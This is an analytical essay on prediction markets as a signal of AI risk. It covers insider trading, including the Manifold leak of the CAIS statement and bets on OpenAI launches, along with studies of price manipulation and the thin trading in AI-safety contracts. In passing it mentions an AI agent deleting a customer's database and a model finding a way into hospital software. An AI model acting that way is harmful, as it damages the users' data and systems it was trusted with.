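Macey and Enriques make a legal argument against a general ban on trading event contracts with nonpublic information. American courts once justified the ban on insider trading in shares on grounds of fairness, but the Supreme Court dropped that reasoning, since one side of almost every trade knows more than the other. The modern ban treats a company's secrets as its property, and treats an employee who trades on them without permission much like a thief. Insider trading in shares matters to the whole economy because companies raise money and households save in the stock market, but event markets serve neither purpose. Macey and Enriques put the value of all outstanding contracts on Polymarket and on Kalshi's US platform at under $500 million, against about $60 trillion of US shares. An informed bet moves money between people who chose to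 gamble and gives everyone else a better forecast for free. A general ban would therefore damage the forecasts, which are the only useful thing these markets produce.

Macey and Enriques's defense does not cover the engineer. They would keep the existing rules against breach of confidence and bar exchanges from listing any contract that gives people a severe incentive to disclose confidential information. Staff at an AI company usually learn about a bad test result at work, under a duty to keep it private. Macey and Enriques want to leave alone traders like the security researcher who finds a flaw in a public model, or the customer whose AI agent has just deleted a database.

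Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung found that skilled outsiders account for much of the accuracy of prediction markets. If so, banning insiders would do little harm to the accuracy of a market on an election or an interest-rate decision, which outsiders can research. It would do more harm in a market on a danger that only a company's staff have seen, because outsiders would have almost nothing to study.

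If the information is treated as property, its owner also decides who may trade on it. A company could let its staff trade on what they know. But the developer of a dangerous model would own the facts about it, so it seems more likely to allow bets on launch dates than on accidents.

### The market that leaked a statement on AI risk

The best-documented case of AI insiders moving a price comes from Manifold, where people bet with a play currency called mana. On May 20, 2023, a user called Quinesweeper opened three markets on whether another well-known letter or statement about AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Quinesweeper knew that one was coming. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, was collecting signatures for a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS published it on May 30, with signatories including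 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Every Manifold market opened at 50%. Traders with no reason to expect a statement within ten days quickly pushed the May market down to 10%. On the first day only one user, Firstuserhere, bought YES, in bets worth about $3 each. Each time, other traders pushed the price back down by selling. Quinesweeper began buying the next day, and some users suspected a simpler fraud, in which the market's creator would buy a lot of YES and then settle the question falsely.

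CAIS found the market and privately asked Quinesweeper to delete it. Quinesweeper sold their YES shares, which briefly lowered the price, and asked Manifold on May 23 to take the markets down. Manifold replied that information security was not a reason it would delete a market. Quinesweeper then hid comments, changed usernames and removed the market from public listings, which made people more curious. That same day another user, Hyperion, who had seen the letter, the list of signatories and the release date, told two friends, and all three bought heavily.

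The insiders then tried to hide their trading. Firstuserhere had told others, truthfully at the time, that the bets were based on suspicion, not inside knowledge. After former colleagues privately confirmed the release date, Firstuserhere stopped commenting, left the denial uncorrected and kept buying. Some of the insiders agreed not to push the price above 55%, so they could keep buying at low prices. Hyperion's group also flooded the comments with copied text and jokes, and some traders came to believe that the price was high only because the market had become a joke.

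The automatic market maker from the earlier example shows why this patience can be more profitable. If the event happens, the engineer earns about $17,000 by buying from 10 cents to 55, compared with $22,900 by buying straight to 99. But if outsiders then sell the price back down to 10, the engineer can do it again and earn about $34,000 over the two rounds. The price is most accurate when rival insiders compete to buy first, which the Manifold insiders had agreed not to do.

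Outsiders still learned a lot. Jack, one of the site's most successful forecasters, was 95% sure that somebody had inside information. He noticed that Firstuserhere would pay up to 90% on the June and July markets but mostly only 30 to 40% on the May one. He concluded that a statement was coming but that its date was uncertain. On May 29 he put the chance of publication at 55% by the end of May and 90 to 95% by June or July. He bought NO on May and YES on the later months, and lost on balance when the statement appeared the next morning. A private conversation with Firstuserhere prompted another trader, Mira, who had been profiting from price swings, to bet more than 150,000 mana (about $1,500) on YES.

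Twenty-four minutes before CAIS posted the statement on Twitter, the price was still 59%. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who had signed the statement and heard a rumor of the release time, then bought it up to 92%. People who knew the answer had been trading in this market for ten days, but a reader who looked only at the May price would have seen odds little better than even. The skilled reader who compared all three markets did better, but still got the date wrong.

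Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, objected that the center needed time to prepare its press release and brief the media, and that an early leak would have weakened the statement. He compared the statement to a book and said that "sloppily rushing a book or an article would not improve epistemics". The public would have learned a few days sooner that a statement existed, but people would have taken it less seriously. The leak never reached the news, so nobody knows how much less seriously. Manifold's staff apologized for the stress but did not commit to deleting such markets in future.

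The argument is strongest when an announcement is about to become public anyway, and would be much weaker if a developer wanted more time to "prepare its media efforts" about an accident.

### What the bets on OpenAI revealed

Similar behavior has appeared in real-money markets. In December 2025 a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new large language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, The Information reported.

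The financial data firm Unusual Whales then looked for the pattern more widely and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, the accounts that hold crypto, as likely to rest on inside knowledge from OpenAI. The bets covered the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and other products. Gizmodo reported that thirteen wallets with no earlier activity bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser, and that all of them had opened within 40 hours of the public unveiling. In early 2026, according to Wired, OpenAI dismissed an employee, whom it did not name, for using confidential company information on prediction markets.

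The product bets named in these reports all concerned launches. No reported bet concerned a failed safety test, a security breach or a risk that OpenAI had kept quiet. The public learned, at most, that a browser would arrive within two days or that a model would come out by the weekend. A launch date is occasionally useful to an overseer. If a developer had promised a testing institute three weeks with a model before release, a sudden jump in the price of the release contract would be a good reason to phone the developer.

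Bets by staff at other AI companies look much the same. In the largest known case at an AI company, prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, in May 2026 with using confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). He allegedly bet on which names would top Google's 2025 "Year in Search" list of popular searches before the company released it. Spagnuolo has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

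### Why nobody bet on a danger

One reason is which contracts venues list. They list product launches because people enjoy betting on them and the bets settle within days on a public fact. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* found the strongest signs of insider trading where a group decides the outcome, since more people then know it beforehand. Winning bets on those markets clustered in the last hour. Product launches are also group decisions that many people know about in advance, so insider bets on them might give only about an hour's warning.

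A second reason is that a contract may settle on whether an incident is reported rather than whether it happened, and this problem would remain even if every AI risk had a contract. The 30-cent contract pays a dollar if a leading developer reports a serious safety incident to a government before July 1. An engineer who knows that an incident has already happened should buy YES if the company plans to report it, because the contract is then worth nearly a dollar. But if executives have decided to keep quiet, and the engineer thinks there is only a 10% chance of any report in time, NO is worth 90 cents and costs 70. The engineer should then buy NO, which lowers the price of YES. An official watching the contract would see the quoted risk drop because an insider had learned of an accident and a cover-up.

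Better contract wording helps only in part. A contract could pay out if the incident becomes public by any route, including a leak to the press, but that may take years, and the insider's money would be tied up until then. Most dangers that outsiders can't see are being deliberately hidden, so an insider who bets on one is in effect betting on how long the secret will last.

### Companies tighten up

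If staff can profit by betting on a company's secrets, the company has a reason to share those secrets with fewer people. Google told ABC News that the material Spagnuolo used was in principle open to all its employees, according to heise's *Insider Trading*. *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise, advises companies to define confidential information broadly enough to cover product launches, regulatory developments and cybersecurity incidents, and stresses access controls and audit logs. *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, recommends new policies and training for contractors as well as employees.

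The loss to AI oversight would be mainly inside the company. Often someone on another team spots a safety problem by reading a test report and recognizing what it means. Limiting each report to the ten people who need it would leave a trader with fewer secrets to sell, but it would also give colleagues fewer chances to object. The forum post on transparency includes this concern, that people may behave worse if they expect leaks.

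It is hard to say how much of this tightening markets would cause, because AI companies already guard their work against rivals and foreign spies. A rule against betting on company information also doesn't stop anybody from reporting a danger to a regulator. The tightening would matter most at companies that still share test results widely, where staff are probably best placed to catch mistakes.

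### Ordinary traders leave

Insiders win money that someone else loses. In the sponsored market example, the outsiders who doubted the danger paid for about 70% of the engineer's profit. A professional dealer protects against such losses by widening the gap between buying and selling prices, and a short calculation gives the size of the gap.

Suppose a dealer thinks the chance of an incident is 10%, and that one order in five comes from someone who already knows the answer. Everyone else buys or sells at random. If the incident is going to happen, 60% of orders will be purchases, made up of all the insiders and half of the rest. If it isn't, 40% will be. The chance of an incident, given that someone has just asked to buy, is

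(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.14

The dealer therefore has to charge 14 cents to break even, and by the same method can pay sellers only about 7 cents. If half the orders come from insiders, the dealer has to buy at about 4 cents and sell at about 25. At those prices, people who trade on hunches or public news mostly stop, insiders become a larger share of those who remain, and the gap between the two prices widens again. The market can end up with no traders, and therefore no useful price.

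Suspicion of insider trading doesn't always drive traders away. The Manifold market drew more of them as rumors of insiders spread, though they were betting play money and enjoying themselves. Kalshi, however, now calls hunting for insiders its top priority. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that the exchange opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first three months of 2026, and that its staff check suspicious bettors against social media and employment records. Presumably Kalshi thinks its customers and business partners care about insider trading.

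A heavily traded election contract can absorb a few insiders because thousands of people bet on elections for fun. Few people would bet on whether a particular laboratory will have a containment failure unless they knew something. The forum post also raises the question of whether such markets would move money from the public to the laboratories, which have both the information and the best trading software. Ordinary traders would probably notice such losses over time.

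### When inspectors bet on what they inspect

People who inspect a company for a living can see its secrets, as its staff can, and a group of Polymarket accounts has raised the question of whether some of these inspectors have been trading. The accounts bet on quarterly earnings, in contracts that pay if a company's profits beat analysts' forecasts. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, audited many of the companies. Auditors often see earnings figures before the public does.

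The trader Matt Lamers noticed the pattern early and described it in eventwaves's *KPMG-Audited Companies are Trading Strangely on Polymarket*. He had built a model to predict earnings results, and its estimates were usually close to the market's. Occasionally the two differed by more than 60 percentage points, and each time the model was wrong. Some accounts bet large sums only on companies that KPMG audited. The market on Wells Fargo's earnings reversed completely the night before the bank reported them. Lamers did not accuse anyone, and at first he doubted that people with information worth millions would use it "to make a few bucks on Polymarket."

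The Wall Street Journal examined a group of Polymarket accounts in September 2026. According to InternetUA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному гравцю $22 тис* (2026), it found that 19 linked accounts, which repeatedly transferred money to one another, had won 41 of 42 bets on 18 companies audited by KPMG and made about $22,000. KPMG said it had zero tolerance for trading on clients' private information and was strengthening its monitoring.

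Many reports conflated this with another story. In August, the Journal had reported that federal prosecutors were investigating a KPMG employee over trading ahead of one company's earnings, and some outlets wrote as if that employee owned the accounts. The Stochastic Parrot's *Roughly $22,000 of Near-Perfect Earnings Bets on KPMG's Audit Clients* (2026), an automated comparison of 13 outlets' coverage, found no report that established the link. Prosecutors were reportedly preparing charges, but as of September 13 they had charged nobody at KPMG.

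The betting record alone is suspicious but not conclusive. The blockchain data firm Bitquery, which counted the bets differently, found 19 wins in 21 markets on KPMG clients. It also found that the same accounts won 11 of 15 bets on companies audited by the other three big firms, about what their average price of 75 cents a contract implied, so they showed no special skill there. If the KPMG bets also cost 75 cents on average, luck alone would produce 19 or more wins in 21 about 7% of the time. The chance of 41 wins in 42 would be about one in 12,000, but several of those bets concerned the same company and so won or lost together. The transfers between accounts and the contrast with other auditors' clients make luck a poor explanation, but they don't show who had inside information.

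Some AI developers now have outside assessors working inside the company who, like auditors, see results before the public does. In one respect they are more tempting to traders than auditors are, because a contract might settle on the report they write. An auditor who knows that profits are up can only bet on it, but an assessor could also decide whether to call a model's behavior "concealment" or "inconsistent reporting" based on which term would win a bet. Even an honest assessor with no bet would know that strangers stood to win or lose money on the choice of words.

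Suspicion may be the greater danger to oversight, even if no assessor has traded. Suppose the price of a contract on a critical finding triples the night before an evaluator publishes. The developer knows that its own staff, the evaluator's staff and perhaps a contractor had seen the draft. The evaluator would find it very hard to prove that the leak came from elsewhere, and the developer can give outside testers less access next time.

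Bets that look like leaks sometimes have innocent explanations. After The New York Times raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races, Abrams (2026) examined the trader's wider history in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting* and found that it suggested other explanations. In November 2026, 16 newly funded accounts made about $350,000 on Jensen Huang's return to the chipmaker Nvidia. According to The Defiant's *Bubblemaps Flags Bets Ahead of Huang’s Nvidia Return* (2026), public records confirm individual bets but don't establish that anybody had inside information. Macey and Enriques note that trading data in general can show that someone knew more than the market, but not whether they broke a promise by using that knowledge.

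### What a whistleblower brings that a price lacks

An engineer who has seen a danger can also report it to a regulator or a journalist. The report can include the test log, the date, the names of witnesses and the email in which a manager chose to go ahead. An investigator can check all of this, question the engineer and ask the company for the records that should match, which can reveal whether the engineer misunderstood the test.

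A jump from 5 cents to 20 gives the investigator none of these things. It could come from an engineer with a test log, a rich gambler with a theory or a rival company making trouble. Copying makes the jump even harder to interpret. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, warns in Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) that unusual bets on Polymarket are highly visible and that large traders and bots often copy them. Copying helps a real leak reach the price quickly, but it can also spread one person's bad guess. An overseer who sees the price at 20 cents can ask the developer whether anything has happened, but the developer can deny it.

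Prices do have some advantages over whistleblowing. Trading under a false name takes less courage than giving evidence, and every overseer can see a price at once, while a whistleblower may pick a regulator that does nothing. A price also reveals very little detail. If a model has found a way into software that hospitals use, a whistleblower's documents could help attackers, whereas a higher chance of "a serious incident" would not. A price would be most useful here as a tip that leads a reporter or inspector to look for someone with documents.

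The same employee could also do both, buying YES at 5 cents and then giving the evidence to a regulator. Many countries protect workers who report wrongdoing, but that protection doesn't cover bets placed on confidential information. American prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with fraud. The evidence might be just as good, but a company accused of hiding an accident would try to discredit the employee by making sure that the regulator, the press and any later court heard about the $10,000 riding on the accusation before they heard about the test.

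## Can someone buy a misleading price?

Price manipulation means trading to move the quoted probability rather than because the trader thinks it is wrong. An AI company might push down the price of a contract on its own next accident to make the risk look small to officials and investors, and a rival or a campaigner might push it up. Many economists expect such attempts to fail, and they have good evidence from election markets. The evidence from small markets, where most contracts on AI risk would trade, is much less reassuring.

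### Why economists expected manipulation to fail

Suppose a charity again sponsors the contract on a serious AI incident, using Hanson's automatic market maker with *b* at $10,000. Well-informed people put the chance at 20%, and YES trades at 20 cents. A developer wants the public to see 5%, so it buys about 15,600 NO contracts for $13,900, which lowers the price of YES to 5 cents. If no incident happens, the contracts pay $15,600 and the developer gains $1,700. If one does, the developer loses the $13,900. Since the true chance is 20%, the developer loses about $1,400 on average.

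A trader who still thinks the probability is 20% can collect that loss by buying YES from 5 cents back up to 20, which costs about $1,700 and earns $1,400 on average. The trader can do this again if the developer pushes the price back down, so the developer is in effect paying people to correct the price.

Traders with better information also make more money when the price is misleading. An engineer who knows that an incident is certain would make about $16,000 by buying until the price rose from 20 cents to 99 cents, but $29,900 if it started at 5 cents, and the extra $13,900 is the developer's stake.

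Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argued that manipulators can make prices more accurate. They adapted a standard model in which some traders pay to research an asset's value and others trade for unrelated reasons. The researchers can profit only because the other traders' orders hide theirs, and a manipulator whose target price is unknown helps hide them. Research then becomes more profitable, so people do more of it, and the price becomes more accurate on average. The manipulator's average target price has no effect in the model because traders allow for the push they expect. Hanson concluded in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that rich manipulators "with legislative agendas would be good for climate change futures markets".

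The argument depends on people who can find out the truth and have money they are willing to risk. An earlier version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result. Such a trader would pay $1,700 for the bet above, although it loses everything four times out of five. Traders must also know that a manipulator may be present and have a fair idea of what manipulators usually want.

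### Manipulators in the laboratory

In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and Porter used volunteers to test whether traders could manipulate a market price. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes the design. Traders exchanged an asset that would pay one of three amounts. The experimenters told half of them one amount it would not pay and told the other half the other wrong amount, so the traders' combined information was enough to identify the right one. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push the price up. The other traders knew the direction of the bias and corrected for it.

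*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, a later experiment by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, added outsiders who had to forecast the asset's value from market prices. Some traders were paid according to those forecasts. These traders tried to move prices, but the forecasts were no less accurate.

Deck and colleagues thought these manipulators had too little money and too weak a motive. They bore their own trading losses, and each could leave the expensive work to the others. In the new experiment, eight ordinary traders each had 300 units of cash and a private hint about whether an asset would pay 100 or nothing. The hints were correct two times out of three. A single manipulator had 1,200 units, a third of all the money, and knew what the asset would pay. The manipulator earned nothing from trading and was paid only for the forecasters' mistakes.

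Without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the best possible estimate from all the hints combined. The correlation was 0.59 in a version with more cash in the market and 0.02 in the sessions with manipulators, where the forecasters did no better than guessing and those with no experience leaned toward the wrong answer.

The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds they played, so the fear of losses may deter less than the theory implies. Rounds with a manipulator had about 26 trades, compared with 16 in rounds without one, so an official who trusts a price because many people seem to be trading could trust a manipulated price more. The unfilled orders still held some information, and the most successful forecasters watched the balance of offers to buy and sell instead of the price. Deck and colleagues showed that a rich and determined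 manipulator can ruin a market, but they did not show how often this would happen. They deliberately favored the manipulator, and only four people played the part, in 16 rounds.

### A century of election betting

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, looked for manipulation in real markets. In the clearest attack, on October 15, 2004, a single trader on the Dublin-based online exchange TradeSports sold enough contracts on George W. Bush's re-election to cut the price from 54 points to 10 in three minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was back within ordinary fluctuation of its level before the attack. An attack a month earlier had cut the price by 13 points, and its effect lasted about 45 minutes. Newspapers reported the October attack, and that coverage may have been its purpose.

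Rhode and Strumpf also studied the New York betting markets of 1880 to 1944, where party officials bet openly and the press regularly accused them of rigging the odds. They found 19 accusations of outright manipulation. Prices in presidential races moved 2 to 12 points and returned to their earlier range within days. In a sample that also included races for governor and mayor, the prices that Democrats had allegedly pushed up were still high five days later. Historical cases like these are hard to interpret because nobody knows how the price would have moved without the alleged manipulation.

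One of the two researchers therefore tried to manipulate the market himself. During the 2000 campaign he placed 11 bets on the Iowa market, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose the candidate. He staked $3,116, about 2% of all the trading in that market. The prices he bet on rose by about 4% in half an hour. Half of the rise had disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. Bets late in the campaign moved prices by about 8%, and other traders took a day to reverse the change.

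These results support the economists, but every market in the study had many traders, a lot of disagreement and few possible outcomes. Rhode and Strumpf leave open which of these traits protect a market.

### What happens in small markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, the play-money site where the statement on AI risk leaked. Users could donate their winnings to charity at 100 mana (the site's currency) to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they selected 817 markets, many of them about AI. They bought YES in a random third until the price rose by 5 points, bought NO in another third until it fell by 5 points, and left the rest alone. No bet could cost more than about $2.

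The average gap between markets pushed up by a two-dollar bet and markets pushed down by one was 10 points at the start. It was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

Some markets recovered faster than others. The table shows how much of the initial gap had gone after a week.

| Type of market | With this feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
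| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| More traders than the median market | 33% | 17% |
| More total trading than the median market | 31% | 19% |

Most of these differences are only statistically suggestive, and Rasooly and Rozzi did not choose at random which markets had many traders. But the pattern matches their model, in which traders partly learn from the price. A trader who privately puts a risk at 20% and sees a price of 15% may decide that other traders have better information, settle on 17%, and push the price only part of the way back to 20%. If everyone adopted the market's price as their own estimate, nobody would push it back at all. An outside forecast, such as one on Metaculus, gives traders another source to base their estimates on.

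Replacing play money with real money made little difference. Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi moved the price by 4 points in 110 of them, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap persisted on all six days for which they had complete data. It seemed to shrink faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure, and these markets were also busier on average. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, prices moved about 43% of the way back with real money and 51% with play money.

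A richer or more patient manipulator might do better than these figures suggest, since Rasooly and Rozzi bet only once in each market. Their main experiment also excluded markets that would not settle by the end of 2025, because such markets are less typical of other platforms. They noted that very distant questions may be relatively easy to manipulate. Contracts on long-term AI risk would be among those.

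### How much money it takes

Moving the price of a popular contract, even briefly, can cost a great deal. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* reports that, based on Kalshi's order book one December afternoon, raising JD Vance's price in the 2028 presidential race from 30 cents to 33 would have cost a little over $30,000. The order book for Ohio's 2028 Senate race was so thin that a large move would have been cheap.

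Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, estimated how much money it takes to keep a price wrong. They simulated an election market with 100 ordinary traders and one "whale", a very rich bettor with a fixed and mistaken view. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. The mathematics behind the simulation gives a simple rule:

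error in the price = whale's share of the money × whale's error

Suppose the true risk of an AI incident is 20% and a developer bets as though it were 5%. With 40% of the money in the market, the developer would pull the price down from 20% to 14%, and with 90%, to 6.5%. If everyone else has staked $50,000 in total, a 90% share costs $450,000.

This rule assumes that the other traders are right on average. In the simulation they nearly are, because each ordinary trader receives a fresh and fairly accurate signal of the truth at every step. Smart and colleagues tested what happens when traders also copy the market price. Moderate copying made little difference to the recovery, but when traders relied on the price alone, errors faded more slowly and the price swung back and forth. They did not test a market in which traders have no good signal.

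### Two large bettors

One case from the 2012 US presidential election is hard to reconcile with the quick correction of misleading prices. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, studied every trade in the election market on Intrade, an exchange that took more than $230 million in bets on the race. One anonymous account bet only on Mitt Romney or against Barack Obama. It placed more than a third of all the bets on Romney to win and lost $6.9 million. Sethi (2013), in *The Romney Whale*, put the loss in the last two weeks alone at close to $4 million.

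The trader kept large standing offers to buy Romney contracts and sell Obama contracts, and other traders had to use these up before the price could move. On election day the Intrade price barely changed for hours while the price on Betfair moved sharply. The offers vanished as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls, and Intrade's price jumped to match Betfair's.

This market had plenty of money and thousands of traders, and anyone could see that Romney contracts were consistently more expensive on Intrade than on Betfair. People could have profited by selling on Intrade and buying on Betfair, and some did, but the gap remained. According to Free Systems, a sudden attempt to move the same market had failed. On October 23, a large order raised Romney's price from about 41 cents to nearly 49, but the spike faded quickly, while the standing offers lasted much longer.

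Rothschild and Sethi thought it more plausible that the trader wanted Romney to look competitive, to help with fundraising, morale and turnout, than that the trader was hedging against the effect of an Obama victory on shares or trying to move share prices. The usual link between election odds and the stock market seems to have broken down in 2012. Someone trading on the price difference between the two exchanges would not have bought Romney on the more expensive one. But a rich supporter who was simply sure that Romney would win could have made much the same trades.

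In 2024 a French bettor staked $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket, which temporarily raised Trump's price. Trump's lead there looked much larger than his lead in the polls, and The Wall Street Journal reported suspicions of an influence campaign. According to Free Systems, the bettor had commissioned private polls and seems to have been trying to make money. Trump won and the bettor made a profit, but if Harris had won, the bettor would have looked much more like the one who backed Romney.

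### Why honest and dishonest bets look alike

An order to buy shows a price and a quantity but not the buyer's reason. A profit-seeking trader normally hides a large purchase, because a rising price makes the rest of it more expensive, while a manipulator wants the price to rise. Open buying therefore gives investigators only a weak clue to manipulation, because the Romney trader bought patiently and an honest trader with fresh news may buy as fast as possible. A loss is also weak evidence, since honest people often lose large bets.

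The best evidence of motive usually comes from outside the market, but few manipulators will state their motive as openly as one party did before the 1999 state election in Berlin. Its local headquarters sent members an email, which Free Systems quotes, asking them to buy the party's contracts in a market that a newspaper reported daily. The party stood at 4.23%, and the email explained that many citizens mistook the market for an opinion poll.

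Suspicion of manipulation does damage by itself. Knowledge Problem's *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market’s Friend* says the possibility of manipulation "taints the purity of the price as a predictor". In *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (2022), Choo, Kaplan and Zultan tested this with managers who could base decisions on market prices. The managers made too little use of the prices when manipulators were present. They also made worse decisions when they suspected manipulation that wasn't happening. An AI developer could benefit from this distrust without placing a bet. If the price of a contract on an incident doubled because an engineer was buying, the developer could blame activists for the rise, and officials would have no quick way to check.

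### Pushing down the price of an AI incident

The incident contract is much easier to manipulate than a presidential election market. Suppose it runs for five years and the developer is worth $500 billion, so that a 1% fall in its value costs its owners $5 billion. In the charity's market, pushing the price from 20 cents to 5 costs the developer $1,400 on average and $13,900 at worst. If traders kept correcting the price, the developer could push it down a hundred times for an average total of $140,000. The threat of losing money, which is supposed to discourage manipulators, would hardly matter.

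If the true risk of an incident is 20%, the developer would also profit four times in five. The Romney trader's losses drew attention, but a developer who profited would look like a sensible skeptic.

The people correcting the price would need about $170,000 over those hundred rounds, and would lose all of it four times out of five. A risk-neutral trader wouldn't mind, but most people would bet only a small part of their savings on those terms. Their money would also be locked up for five years, whereas election traders get their winnings within weeks or months and can use them to correct the next distortion. But anyone sure that the probability is 20% could buy at up to about 16 cents and still do better on average than with a bond paying 4% a year, so the wait is not the main obstacle.

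The harder problem is that no outsider can be sure of the 20%. Election traders can compare a price with polls and other exchanges, but nobody publishes a poll on accidents at a particular laboratory. When the price drops to 5 cents, an outsider can reasonably suspect that the seller knows something reassuring, since a developer's own staff know the most about its safety work. Staff might sell because the latest tests went well or because the company wants a lower price, and the trades would look the same. If outsiders respond by lowering their own estimates, a false price stays in place, as in Rasooly and Rozzi's model.

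AI forecasters could supply part of the missing outside estimate, but they would have to work without seeing the market price, because a forecaster that relies on a manipulated price will repeat its error.

Hanson and Oprea's argument requires traders to suspect manipulation, which is the easiest of its conditions to meet. Everyone would guess that the developer wants a low price and that its rivals and critics want a high one. But traders who suspect manipulation still don't know how far to correct the price, because 5 cents could be the unmanipulated price or a 20-cent price that somebody has pushed down. Only insiders would know, and they would still have an incentive to correct it. The lower the developer pushes the price, the more an engineer with bad news can make, though only by breaking a duty of confidence.

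A sponsor could make the price harder to move by putting up more money. With *b* at $1 million, the sponsor would risk about $693,000, and each push from 20 cents to 5 would cost the developer $140,000 on average and $1.4 million at worst. A company worth $500 billion could still afford that easily. The change would matter more to the engineer, who could now make nearly $3 million by buying until the price rose from 5 cents to 99.

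## What would markets do to public attention?

A developer that pays to hold down the market's estimate of its own product's risk gains nothing unless officials, reporters or investors look at that estimate. Whether they look depends on which questions markets list and promote, and which prices newsrooms report.

### Where the trading goes

Since July 2024, sport has made up 80% of trading on Kalshi, crypto 7% and politics 4%, according to Pew Research Center. On Polymarket, sport has made up 39%, politics 32% and crypto 20%. Every other subject, from the weather to the words a politician will use in a speech, shares about a tenth of the trading on each venue. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Polymarket, based on cash paid instead of possible payouts. Sport, politics and crypto took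 92.4% of the money, and the next twelve subjects together took 6%.

What people trade depends partly on what a venue offers. In October and November 2024, before Kalshi sold sports contracts, politics made up 90% of its volume. Most of the recent growth has come from sport. Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, when the football World Cup ended (Radde, 2026, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*). Kalshi's market on the final alone drew about $1.9 billion (The Block, *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July*). On September 13, during the first full weekend of the American football season, American football contracts made up 59% of the industry's volume, measured by possible payouts (ReadWrite, 2026, *Prediction Market Volume*).

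Questions about AI safety attract very little trading by comparison. In December 2024, Kalshi opened a contract on whether any major AI company would pause research for safety reasons before 2027. In June 2026, ClearMarket's tracking page for the contract listed it at 10%, with $4 traded in the previous day and about $5,000 in total. Longterm Wiki gives a total of about $27,000, based on a February copy of Kalshi's page. The totals may differ because one counts cash and the other counts possible payouts. Even using the higher figure, people traded about 70,000 times as much on one football match.

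Some dangers do attract bettors. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* calls risk monitoring the one area where the questions people bet on match the ones readers want answered, and gives military strikes, measles cases and bank failures as examples. These are familiar events that can be dated and counted. AI accidents have less history for bettors to study, and there is less agreement on how to count them.

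### Why slow questions lose out

Venues earn fees when people trade. Suppose a venue takes 1% of every stake. A customer who bets the same $100 on a game every weekend and roughly breaks even pays about $260 in fees over five years, while one who puts $100 into a five-year contract on an AI disaster and waits pays $1.

People can also trade a long-dated contract many times before it resolves, so a distant date doesn't rule out high volume. The 2028 presidential race has already drawn $3.1 billion, more than all of the 2026 midterms, according to Radde. But the race has a steady supply of news that people enjoy arguing about, which the AI contract lacks. An AI safety question might go months without any public development, and the venue would earn nothing from it in those months.

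Disputes over settlement add to the cost. Nobody contests a football score, but the AI pause contract settles on reporting by The New York Times, so traders are in effect betting on whether the newspaper will publish a particular kind of article. Longterm Wiki notes that companies often delay releases for safety reasons without announcing a pause, so a dispute over the outcome is easy to foresee. A venue would have to pay staff to handle that dispute for a few thousand dollars of trading.

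*Sports dominate prediction markets*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the present mix of markets. It argues that games happen constantly and have clear results, so they attract traders and money, and some of both moves on to other subjects. It cites Kalshi's own data showing that over a third of sports traders also trade on something else. The argument is reasonable for elections and inflation, which have large audiences of their own.

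The spillover from sports trading may not reach far, though. Risk.net's *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* reported patchy liquidity in financial and economic contracts even after the two platforms had traded nearly $100 billion in total. If sports fans don't make interest-rate contracts easy to trade, they are unlikely to do so for a contract on a laboratory's containment procedures.

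Venues also spend money to steer attention. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) reports that a New York City Council inquiry preliminarily found deceptive marketing meant to create "buzz" among young users. A venue has little reason to advertise a contract that hardly anyone will trade.

### Odds in the newsroom

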